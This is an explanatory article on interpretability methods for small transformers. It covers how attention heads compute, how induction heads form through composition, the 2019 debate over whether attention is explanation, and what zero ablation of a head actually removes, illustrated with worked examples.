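# Ablation as evidence for what attention heads do in small transformers

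## What is an attention head, and what does an explanation of one claim?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. A transformer has many heads; GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still heavily studied, has 144. Training doesn't label the heads, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, work out afterwards what individual heads do. They usually test a proposed answer by ablation, which means removing or replacing the head's output while the model runs and measuring what changes. How much that test proves depends on what people mean when they say that a head "does" something, and therefore on how a head fits into the rest of the model.

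### From text to logits

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains for beginners how the model does this. The model first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding, a list of numbers that has a few hundred entries in small models. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept separately at each token position. Every later component takes this sum as input and adds its output to it.

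After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the sum at each position into logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

Loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that came next. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and an even guess over 50,000 tokens gives 10.8. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gave GPT-2 small four random words, followed by the first three again. The model's average loss on the missing fourth word was 0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability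 of about 44%.

A standard transformer layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position on its own. Only the heads carry information from one position to another.

### What one head computes

Stack the residual stream vectors as the rows of a matrix x, one row per position. The output of a head is then

h(x) = A x W_OV

Here A is the attention pattern, a square table of weights. Row i gives the weights that position i places on itself and on each earlier position. These weights add up to 1, and later positions get none. Saying that a head "attends" from position i to position j means only that the entry in row i, column j is large. W_OV is a fixed matrix, learned in training, that transforms the resulting weighted sum before it is added to the residual stream. It acts on each position's vector separately, so only A mixes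 information across positions.

W_OV stays the same from one text to the next, but the head computes A afresh each time. Every position supplies a query vector and a key vector, both linear functions of the residual stream there, and the score between two positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other. Folding the query and key matrices into a single W_QK gives

A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ / √d)

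with the softmax running along each row, and d standing for the head's internal width, commonly 64. The part of the head that determines A is its QK circuit, and the part that determines what it writes is its OV circuit. This notation follows Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The framework itself comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who write vectors as columns, so that their products run in the opposite order.

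Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two circuits separately. They imagine running a model that has heads but no MLPs and recording every attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens because the only nonlinear step, the softmax inside A, has become a constant.

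Heads in the same layer also work independently of each other, although ordinary code hides this. The usual implementation joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. With 12 heads of width 64, the joined vector has 768 entries and the matrix has 768 rows. Cut the matrix into 12 blocks of 64 rows, and the product becomes a sum of 12 smaller products, one for each head:

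x_new = x + h1(x) + h2(x) + … + h12(x)

So each head makes a well-defined contribution, which we can subtract if we do so before the code combines it with the other heads' contributions.

Because the rest of the model receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, training does not directly favor keeping one job inside one head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines this with transformers trained on sequences in which several independent hidden processes run at once, so that the correct computation is known in advance. Each process needs its own update, but the heads need not divide the work by process, because the task constrains only their combined contribution. "What does this head do?" can therefore be a badly posed question for some heads, whatever method is used to answer it.

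### Why the usual test bed is so small

Much of the basic work on heads uses models with one or two layers and no MLPs at all. The attraction is that one can write out the whole model as a sum. With a single layer of heads, the residual stream ends up as the embeddings x plus one term per head. Multiplying through by W_U gives

logits = x W_U + Σ_h A^h x W_OV^h W_U

where the sum runs over the heads h. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term is now one complete route from input tokens to logits. The first term is the direct path. It involves no other position, so all it can contribute is which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to exactly one head.

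Because the heads in this model take their input straight from the embeddings, each circuit reduces to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table holds the attention score between any two tokens, and the other holds how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. That is a lot to read, but the tables leave out no step of the computation.

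The tables also show a limit of one-layer models. A head's contribution always has the form "earlier token … current token, next token", and it splits into one factor for the earlier and current tokens and another for the earlier and next tokens. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot link "in" to "mind". Most of the capacity in these models goes into crude copying, where attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next in places where it would be plausible anyway. By one summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

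A second layer adds more than extra heads, because its heads take as input a stream that already contains the output of the first layer. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two heads can then compose:

- In V-composition, the later head picks up what the earlier head wrote and moves it on again.
- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries.
- In K-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys.

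V-composition adds one term to the logits for every pair of heads, one from each layer. With 12 heads per layer, the expansion has 1 direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 pair terms. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the pair terms contributed little. Q- and K-composition matter a great deal in the second layer's attention patterns, but they add no terms to the expansion.

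Two attention heads compose when a head in a later layer uses the output of a head in an earlier one. Without composition, a two-layer model with one head in each layer is equivalent to a one-layer model with two heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) relies on this when it compares these two designs at about the smallest scale possible, with a residual stream only 8 numbers wide.

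The equations leave out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and whose nonlinearity prevents the expansion. Elhage and colleagues omitted MLPs partly because they had made little progress in understanding them. The equations also ignore layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each component takes its input and, in a real model, makes every term depend slightly on all the others. An account that is exact for a two-layer attention-only model is therefore a hypothesis about GPT-2 small that still needs testing.

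### The induction head

The best-studied product of composition is the induction head. Given a text of the form "A B … A", it raises the probability that B comes next, whatever A and B happen to be. Take the six tokens

red fox ran home . red

and suppose the model has to predict the seventh. A head at the last position ought to attend to "fox" and raise its logit. The difficulty is that nothing in the embedding of "fox" connects it with "red". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give this as the reason why the job takes two layers: B and the second A share no information at the start, so a query built from one has nothing to match in a key built from the other.

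A previous-token head in the first layer supplies the missing information. From every position, it attends to the position just before. At position 2, it attends to "red" and writes a transformed copy of that token's embedding into the stream. Position 2 then holds both the embedding of "fox" and the information that the previous token was "red". The other positions likewise receive information about their own previous tokens.

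The second-layer head does the matching. Write e(k) for the embedding of the token at position k, and P for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the stream at position j contains e(j) + e(j−1) P. The second-layer score between positions i and j then includes the term

e(i) W_QK Pᵀ e(j−1)ᵀ

which compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If training has shaped W_QK and P so that the term is large whenever those two tokens are the same, the last position of the example (i = 6, "red") scores high against position 2, whose predecessor is also "red". Suppose that score is 5 and the other five scores are 0. Softmax then puts 97% of the weight on "fox". This is K-composition: the earlier head has changed the keys, and through them the later head's attention pattern.

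The rest is ordinary copying. The OV circuit of the second-layer head takes the embedding of "fox" from position 2 and writes a vector to position 6 that raises the logit of "fox". When the text contains no earlier copy of the current token, the attention weights must still sum to one. In that case, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the first token of the text and wrote almost nothing.

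Several groups have since found this circuit in trained models. Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, small enough that all its weights could be displayed readably. The first layer's matrix showed each position attending to the one before, the second layer's showed attention to whatever the first had retrieved, and the output matrix showed copying. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads at the same time, around training step 200, just as the loss fell. Elhage and colleagues had earlier fed their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though the string had none of the statistical patterns of normal English.

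Real circuits are more complicated than the minimal one. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their model composed with a single first-layer head. After fixing a bug in the code behind their diagram, they found that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report that GPT-2 seems to get the same result by a second method. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and fetches that copy's position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift the position forward by one and attend to the token there.

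### Three claims in one explanation

"This head does induction" combines three claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

- The attention claim: from the second A, the head attends to B.
- The writing claim: what the head adds to the residual stream there raises the logit of B.
- The dependence claim: the model predicts B as well as it does because the head attends and writes in this way.

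Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by the attention claim and the writing claim alone, which they call prefix matching and copying. They test both on repeated sequences of random tokens. They based the definition on behaviour because the weights of larger models with MLPs were too hard to analyse, so it includes heads that work by either of the two mechanisms above. The definition does not cover dependence, which they investigated separately, using ablation and other methods.

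Heads that attend in similar ways can write different outputs. Olsson and colleagues scored heads of a 40-layer model on prefix matching, which concerns where a head attends, and copying, which concerns what it writes. A head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A head involved in translating between English, French and German scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On a repeated random sequence, the two heads would have similar attention patterns but different outputs. They guess that later layers have to process the translation head's output further before it affects the right logit.

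### Observation and intervention

Researchers gather evidence for these claims by observation, which means running the model unaltered and recording what happens inside it, or by intervention, which means changing something inside the model and recording what follows. This distinction predates transformers, and its best-known form is Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates seeing from doing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives medical examples: inferring a disease from a symptom is a question about seeing, and predicting whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x occurred, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody makes x occur. The two can differ, for instance because a third factor produces both x and y.

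Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the hierarchy to research on language models. They class pictures of attention patterns as observation and ablation as intervention, and argue that evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, similarly argue that pictures are good for generating hypotheses about a head, but that testing whether the head drives the behaviour requires an intervention.

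Observation is enough to check the attention claim. The model computes the table A, so recording A over plenty of text shows where the head attends on text of that kind. Observation can also check much of the writing claim, because multiplying the head's recorded output by W_U gives the amount it adds directly to each logit. The recording does not show how later components use that output.

The dependence claim is about what would happen to the model's prediction if the head were removed. An induction head can attend to B and raise B's logit while a second head does the same, so the model might still predict B without the first head. Recording an unaltered run cannot rule this out.

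The account of the mechanism also contains another, implicit dependence claim, that the induction head attends to B *because of* the previous-token head. Neither head's attention pattern shows this. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone who read the patterns without knowing about K-composition would completely misunderstand the previous-token head. The natural test is to change that head's output and see whether the induction head's pattern changes too.

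The one alternative to intervening is to read the weights and work out what any change would do. Muşat and colleagues could do this because their matrices completely describe their model's behaviour. GPT-2 small, with 144 heads and an MLP in every layer, is far too large for anyone to do the algebra by hand, so in practice the dependence claim for that model rests on experiments.

If the loss goes up when a researcher removes a head, the model depended on something in that head's output on those inputs. But the increase does not show where the head attended or which logits it raised or lowered. Removing either the previous-token head or the induction head from the minimal circuit would eliminate the prediction of "fox", even though the previous-token head, at the final "red", attends to the full stop and writes no information about "fox".

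## What do attention patterns show, and why is that only correlation?

Most hypotheses about attention heads start from a heat map of the attention pattern, which is a table of numbers between 0 and 1. The heat map has a row for each current position, a column for each position it can attend to, and darker cells for larger weights. Some shapes are easy to recognise. A previous-token head produces a dark stripe just below the diagonal. An induction head produces a parallel stripe further down when the text repeats itself. A head that attends to the first token produces a dark column on the left.

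A heat map covers only one text, and anyone who looks through enough heat maps will find a pattern that seems meaningful. Researchers therefore define a score for the pattern and compute it for every head.

### Scoring a pattern

The usual score for induction heads measures prefix matching, the attention half of the definition that Olsson and colleagues use. Take a block of L random tokens and repeat it once, which gives 2L positions. In the second copy, the token at position i last occurred at position i − L, and the token that followed it then is at i − L + 1. That is where an induction head should attend. In its simplest form, the score is the average weight on those positions:

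S = (1/L) Σ A(i, i − L + 1), summed over i = L + 1, …, 2L

If the block is "p q r s", the model receives "p q r s p q r s". The score averages the attention weights in four cells of the table, which are from position 5 to 2, 6 to 3, 7 to 4 and 8 to 5. If those weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.16.

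Longer blocks make the test more discriminating. With 50-token blocks, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores only about 0.014. Very short blocks can mislead because, if the block length L is 2, the target is the previous position and a previous-token head gets a perfect score.

The formula contains only A, so setting the head's W_OV to zero would not change its score, even though the head would no longer add anything to the residual stream. Heads chosen by such a score may explain only part of a model's copying.

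### From weight to effect

Leaving layer normalization aside, the amount that a head adds directly to the logit of token t at position i, because of what it attends to at position j, is

A(i, j) × (x_j W_OV W_U)_t

where x_j is the residual stream vector at position j. A heat map shows only the first factor. A weight of 0.9 can therefore go with almost no effect, and there are several ways for this to happen.

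One reason a high attention weight may not mean a large effect is that the head can be moving a very short vector. W_OV is the product of two narrower matrices. W_V turns the stream vector at position j into a value vector, v_j, which has 64 entries in GPT-2 small, and W_O turns the weighted sum of value vectors into the head's output. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found in experiments that heads that did not focus on the relevant token had to focus on irrelevant ones, because the weights must sum to 1, and that modified versions of softmax reduced this surplus attention. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads in this situation sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position, and that the value vectors there are small.

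Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on a later token, whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the later token one of length 0.5. The heat map shows the head attending mostly to the first token, but most of the head's output comes from the later one. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot value-weighted patterns, in which each cell shows A(i, j) ‖v_j‖, the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

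Value-weighting accounts for the length of vectors but not their direction. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a head whose output raised all 50,000 logits by 3 would have no direct effect on the prediction. Long vectors from two positions can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads attend mainly to the current token and delete information already in the stream by writing its negative. On a heat map, such a head would look the same as one that copies the current token. A better display puts the attention weights next to the head's effect on the logit of the actual next token, as Elhage and colleagues did for an induction head on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, though this still shows only the head's direct effect.

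Finally, another head may be responsible for the pattern. In the "red fox" example, the induction head attends to "fox" because its query matches information about "red" that the previous-token head left there. The heat map shows only a dark cell in the column labelled "fox", which wrongly suggests that the query matches "fox" itself.

### When the simple reading works

Elhage and colleagues generalise from such cases, though only for models without MLPs. When a head acts in isolation, as every head in a one-layer model does, we can correctly read a large weight from i to j as meaning that the head moves information about token j to position i.

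Composition between heads makes attention patterns harder to interpret. With Q- or K-composition, earlier heads help produce the pattern, so the head may not have matched the tokens that label the rows and columns. With V-composition, the information that a head moves from position j may have come from another position. If a second-layer head puts a weight of 0.9 on position 5, and a first-layer head at position 5 put 0.8 on position 2, then the route from position 2 to the current position has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Neither head's heat map shows this route, which appears only in the product of the two attention matrices. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they guess that models may get information from two tokens back through two one-token steps.

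The reliability of a heat map therefore depends on how much composition there is, which the heat map does not show. Gradients, a common alternative, measure how much the output responds to a tiny change, and they also work poorly on this example. When an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one position, a tiny change to the key there barely alters the weight, so a gradient-based method would assign little importance to the token before "fox", although the match depends on it.

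Even when a head acts alone, its attention pattern is only correlational evidence of what it does. Suppose that over thousands of texts, a model predicts B correctly much more often when a certain head attends to B. Repetition in the text could cause both, by making this head attend to B and other heads raise B's logit. The association would then be just as strong if this head wrote nothing to the residual stream.

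### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued about how much this matters in practice, mostly using models that were not transformers. The typical model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gave each state a weight, and a classifier received the weighted sum. Researchers often shaded the heavily weighted words and presented the shading as an explanation of the model's decision.

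Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the words with high attention weights were responsible for a decision, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared the ranking of words by attention with their rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

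"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether changing a model's attention weights changed its predictions. It shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed its output, a number between 0 and 1, by a median of only 0.006, and a constructed set of weights that emphasised "was" gave almost the same output as the original. In some cases, such as diagnosing diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, moving attention away from a few words did change the prediction, probably because those words carried the evidence.

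When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM encoder with a layer that processed each word separately, the average τ on film reviews rose substantially, to about 0.65. They suggest that a BiLSTM's hidden state can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on the twelfth state is not really a weight on the twelfth word. A transformer's residual stream has the same problem from the second layer on.

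Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, intervened more directly by changing only the final attention layer of text classifiers with recurrent, convolutional or no encoders. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight usually had a larger effect. But in their hierarchical recurrent models, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test cases, even though the layer typically attended over ten or fewer sentences. They then removed items one at a time until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, removing items in order of gradient instead of attention weight took fewer removals in more than half of the test cases. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

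Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, also using BiLSTMs. Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and chosen new weights separately for each text. A film review has 179 words on average, and the model reduces all those weights to a single output, so many combinations of weights unsurprisingly give the same answer, even though a trained model might never produce them.

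Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. They succeeded, though the attention differed less than in the text-by-text search. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69.

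They also found that some of the tasks were poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions, because models did nearly as well without learned attention. On a news classification task, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention.

Their best evidence in favour of attention came from using the BiLSTM's learned attention weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

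Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to the title question depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its decision. Attention can provide a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, and they agreed that the alternative models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

None of these three papers tested transformer heads, and their numbers do not apply to transformers. In the models they studied, the classifier received information about the text only through the attention layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every head, and dozens of other heads process the same text. If anything, a transformer has more ways to make the same prediction when one head's attention pattern changes.

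### Removing whole heads

In May 2019, two groups took the question to transformers and removed whole heads instead of changing the weights on individual words.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed one head at a time from a trained English-to-French translation model and from BERT, a language model with 144 heads, by multiplying the head's output by 0. They then measured performance on test data. The full translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part that processes the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing 4 of those raised the score. The largest drop was 0.53.

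Most layers could work with only one head. But in the last layer of the heads that connect the French output to the English input, keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 points. The effects of removing individual heads on one test set also correlated, at above 0.5, with the effects on a different kind of text, so at least some of the differences between heads were not just noise.

This made head removal a test with a measured outcome and a threshold for significance. When removing a head made no difference, Michel and colleagues concluded only that the head was redundant given the rest of the model. Their paper does not compare the effects of removal with attention weights, although Kadem and Zheng credit them with showing that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

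In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied both attention patterns and the effects of removing heads. They examined the 48 heads that process the source sentence in translation models, first sorting them by pattern. A positional head gave its largest weight to the same relative position, such as the next word, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head attended to words in a particular grammatical relation. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

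The syntactic heads in the English-to-Russian model show why a pattern score needs a baseline. The best head for linking verbs to their direct objects chose the right word 78% of the time. Always choosing the most common relative position would have been right 41% of the time, so the head was clearly tracking more than position. The best head for linking nouns to their adjectives had a similar score of 74%, but the baseline was 72%.

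To find out which heads were necessary, Voita and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and continued training the model with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. When 17 heads were left, they still covered all the functions the researchers had identified from the attention patterns, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. Kadem and Zheng list positional heads among the least important, contrary to the original paper, which places them among the most important.

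So in this case, the heads identified by their attention patterns did matter. Heads with sharp attention also tended to be important, with one clear exception. The rare-word head ranked as the most important in its layer, although it spread its attention widely. But unlike plain ablation, gating with further training let the remaining heads adapt, and some positional heads took on syntactic functions as others were removed. The experiment therefore shows which heads a model keeps when it is trained to use fewer, and these may differ from the heads the original model relied on.

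### Patterns that predict a rule without supporting it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared attention patterns with ablations in small transformers. They trained 270 models, with one to three layers and two or four heads per layer, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other accepts it only if the brackets are properly nested. The string "())(" passes the first rule but fails the second, because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of training and used them afterwards to test which rule each model had learned.

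They then examined attention on familiar strings only. They call a bracket a violation if closings outnumber openings at that point in the string. In some models, a head's attention separated violations from all other brackets. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the unseen strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, about a third of the models that did so had no such head.

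A model's depth and training settings predicted its rule even better than its attention patterns did, as long as the researchers had already seen other models with the same settings. For settings they had not seen, these predictors did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.73 for attention patterns. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

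For the ablation, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, which erases the attention pattern but leaves the OV circuit in place. The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always favoured violations, and erasing the patterns made models with these heads follow the nesting rule less well on unseen strings. Sign-matching heads favoured violations only if the string's last bracket was itself a violation, and erasing the patterns made models with these heads follow the rule better. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. Both types of head correlated with the nesting rule, but only violation-detecting heads helped models follow it, while sign-matching heads, which were far more common, hindered them.

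This contrast appears when the researchers classify heads by their patterns on the unseen strings. When they classified heads by their patterns on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to reduce rule-following for both types. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed their behaviour between the two sets of strings, which may explain part of the difference. The study therefore shows that a pattern's success as a predictor is a poor guide to what the head contributes, but not that every predictive pattern worked against the rule.

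In a second experiment, Li and colleagues examined 79 six-layer models that turned English statements into questions. Some models had an early head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb, such as the second "does" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". These models were more likely than the others to move the correct verb in unfamiliar sentences, but ablating those heads changed average performance by less than one percentage point.

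If training produces both an attention pattern and a rule, the pattern can predict that the model follows the rule without helping it do so. A model that learns nesting probably has to represent each bracket's depth, and that information may then affect the attention of heads that don't contribute usefully to the final decision. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be by-products of this kind, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

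### A biological test case

The same question arises in biology, where researchers have used attention to infer which genes regulate which others. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this inference on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Geneformer is not a small model, with 316 million parameters and 324 heads, but the experiment is an unusually direct comparison of attention patterns and ablation.

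Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention between pairs of genes matched a database of known regulatory links. He then zeroed heads and measured how well the model's attention scores predicted which genes would change when experimenters suppressed another gene.

| Heads zeroed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 best matches to known regulation | 0.704 |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 |
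| 50 best matches | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

The small drop for the random heads was statistically significant, but none of the changes for the best-matching heads were. On this measure, the heads that looked most like regulators mattered less than heads picked at random.

The measure may partly explain this result. The starting value of 0.704 equals the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation experiments also took their scores from layer 13, zeroing heads in later layers could not have changed them. That would explain why removing all 18 heads of layer 14 left the score unchanged. Removing the best-matching heads changed the model's logits far more than removing random heads did, so the best-matching heads do affect the model's output. It is safer to conclude only that matching known regulation did not make a head important for this prediction.

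In a separate analysis, Kendiukhov statistically controlled for how active and variable each gene was, and attention lost about three quarters of its above-chance ability to recover the known links. This suggests that much of the apparent match with regulation came from properties of individual genes. Common causes like these make correlational evidence hard to interpret.

### What patterns are good for

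A single run of GPT-2 small gives the attention patterns of all 144 heads on a text, while ablating the heads one at a time takes another 144 runs. Patterns are therefore a good way to decide which heads to ablate and on what text. If a stripe in a head's pattern appears only when a text repeats itself, researchers should measure the ablated model's loss on the repeated part, because an average over ordinary text could hide the effect.

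Attention patterns also suggest precise hypotheses. The rule for induction heads came from patterns on ordinary text, where Elhage and colleagues noticed that some second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the token about to come next. Only later did they test the rule on repeated random tokens. With a rule that exact, researchers can replace a head's real pattern with an idealised one to see whether the model still behaves the same way.

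Prediction is sometimes enough. For example, someone choosing among bracket models like those of Li and colleagues could reasonably prefer one with a sign-matching head, because such a model would probably follow the nesting rule. But strengthening that head to reinforce the rule might well make the model worse at following it.

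## How is a head zeroed out, and what exactly is removed?

In zero ablation, a researcher runs the model twice on the same texts, once normally and once with one head's output set to zero at every position, and compares the loss or logits. The weights stay fixed, so the model does not adapt to the missing output. The rise in loss is the head's measured effect. If the loss falls instead, the model predicts those texts better without the head.

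Olsson and colleagues liken ablation to a knockout experiment in biology, which disables one gene to find out what it does. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations on their small models, each on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. They estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the 1.33 power of a model's size, because a larger model has more heads and each run takes longer. A model ten times larger therefore needs about 21 times as much compute. Ablating heads in GPT-2 small takes very little compute, and Huang ran a whole set of experiments on its 144 heads in 199 seconds without a graphics processor.

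An ablation result applies only to the model and training checkpoint tested. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) gives typical results from a four-layer model with 16 heads, ablated one at a time at three stages of training. Before the model's sudden improvement on its task, no removal raised the loss by more than about 0.02 nats. In the middle of the improvement, removing one first-layer head raised the loss by 1.41 nats, cutting the typical probability of the right answer to about a quarter of what it had been. Afterwards, removing any one of the four first-layer heads raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats.

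### A worked example

Suppose a one-layer model with two heads has to choose between the tokens B, C and D, and B is correct. Each path adds something to the three logits:

- direct path: (1, 1, 0)
- head 1: (3, 0, 0)
- head 2: (0, 1, 0)

The intact model adds up all three lines. Ablating a head deletes its line.

| Removed | Logits for B, C, D | Probability of B | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
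| Nothing | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 0.143 |
| Head 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 24.5% | 1.408 |
| Head 2 | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 0.066 |
| Both heads | 1, 1, 0 | 42.2% | 0.862 |

The model clearly depends on head 1 here. Removing head 2 helps because head 2 raises the logit of a wrong token, but head 2 may still be useful on other texts. If C had been correct, removing head 2 would have raised the loss from 2.143 to 3.066 nats. Over a set of such texts in which B was correct nine times out of ten, removing head 2 would raise the loss by an average of only 0.023 nats, with many small decreases and a few large increases.

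The effects on loss also aren't additive. Removing head 1 raises the loss by 1.265 nats and removing head 2 lowers it by 0.077, which sums to an increase of 1.188, but removing both raises it by only 0.719. The two heads don't interact in this example, so the gap comes entirely from the softmax and the logarithm. Differences between logits, however, are additive. Removing head 1 changes B's lead over C by −3, removing head 2 changes it by +1, and removing both changes it by −2.

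In real models, removing several heads together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing each of four first-layer heads on its own lowered a model's accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. These drops sum to 0.366, but removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.692.

A score built from two losses can improve even when the model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning, the model's use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In their small attention-only models, ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to raise this score. Their explanation is that the model can predict some tokens either from ordinary patterns of language or from the earlier text, so when an ablation damages the first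 route, the model relies more on the second. For example, if an ablation raised the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.5 nats and the loss at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.9, the score would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Zeroing the output or zeroing the weights

In a model without biases, a head's output is h(x) = A x W_OV. If W_OV is zero, the output is zero for every text and every attention pattern. So zeroing the output during each run gives the same logits as zeroing W_OV once in the stored weights.

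Many models, including GPT-2 small, also have biases, which are learned constants added to the results of matrix multiplications. Let b_V be the constant that the head adds to each of its value vectors, and W_O its own block of the output matrix. Each row of A sums to 1, so averaging a constant over positions returns the same constant. The output becomes

h(x) = A x W_OV + 1 b_V W_O

where 1 is a column of ones. The head now adds the fixed vector b_V W_O at every position, whatever the text says and wherever the head attends. Zeroing the output removes this vector, while zeroing W_V, or the product W_OV, leaves it in place. Zeroing the head's block of W_O removes everything.

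In the worked example, head 2 adds 1 to C's logit. Suppose that 0.6 of this comes from the constant. Zeroing W_V would then give logits of (4, 1.6, 0) and a loss of 0.103 nats, compared with 0.066 for zeroing the output. Either method can be right, depending on the question. Someone studying what the head moves between positions might want to keep the constant, since it carries no information from one position to another, but someone measuring how the model would do without the head should remove it.

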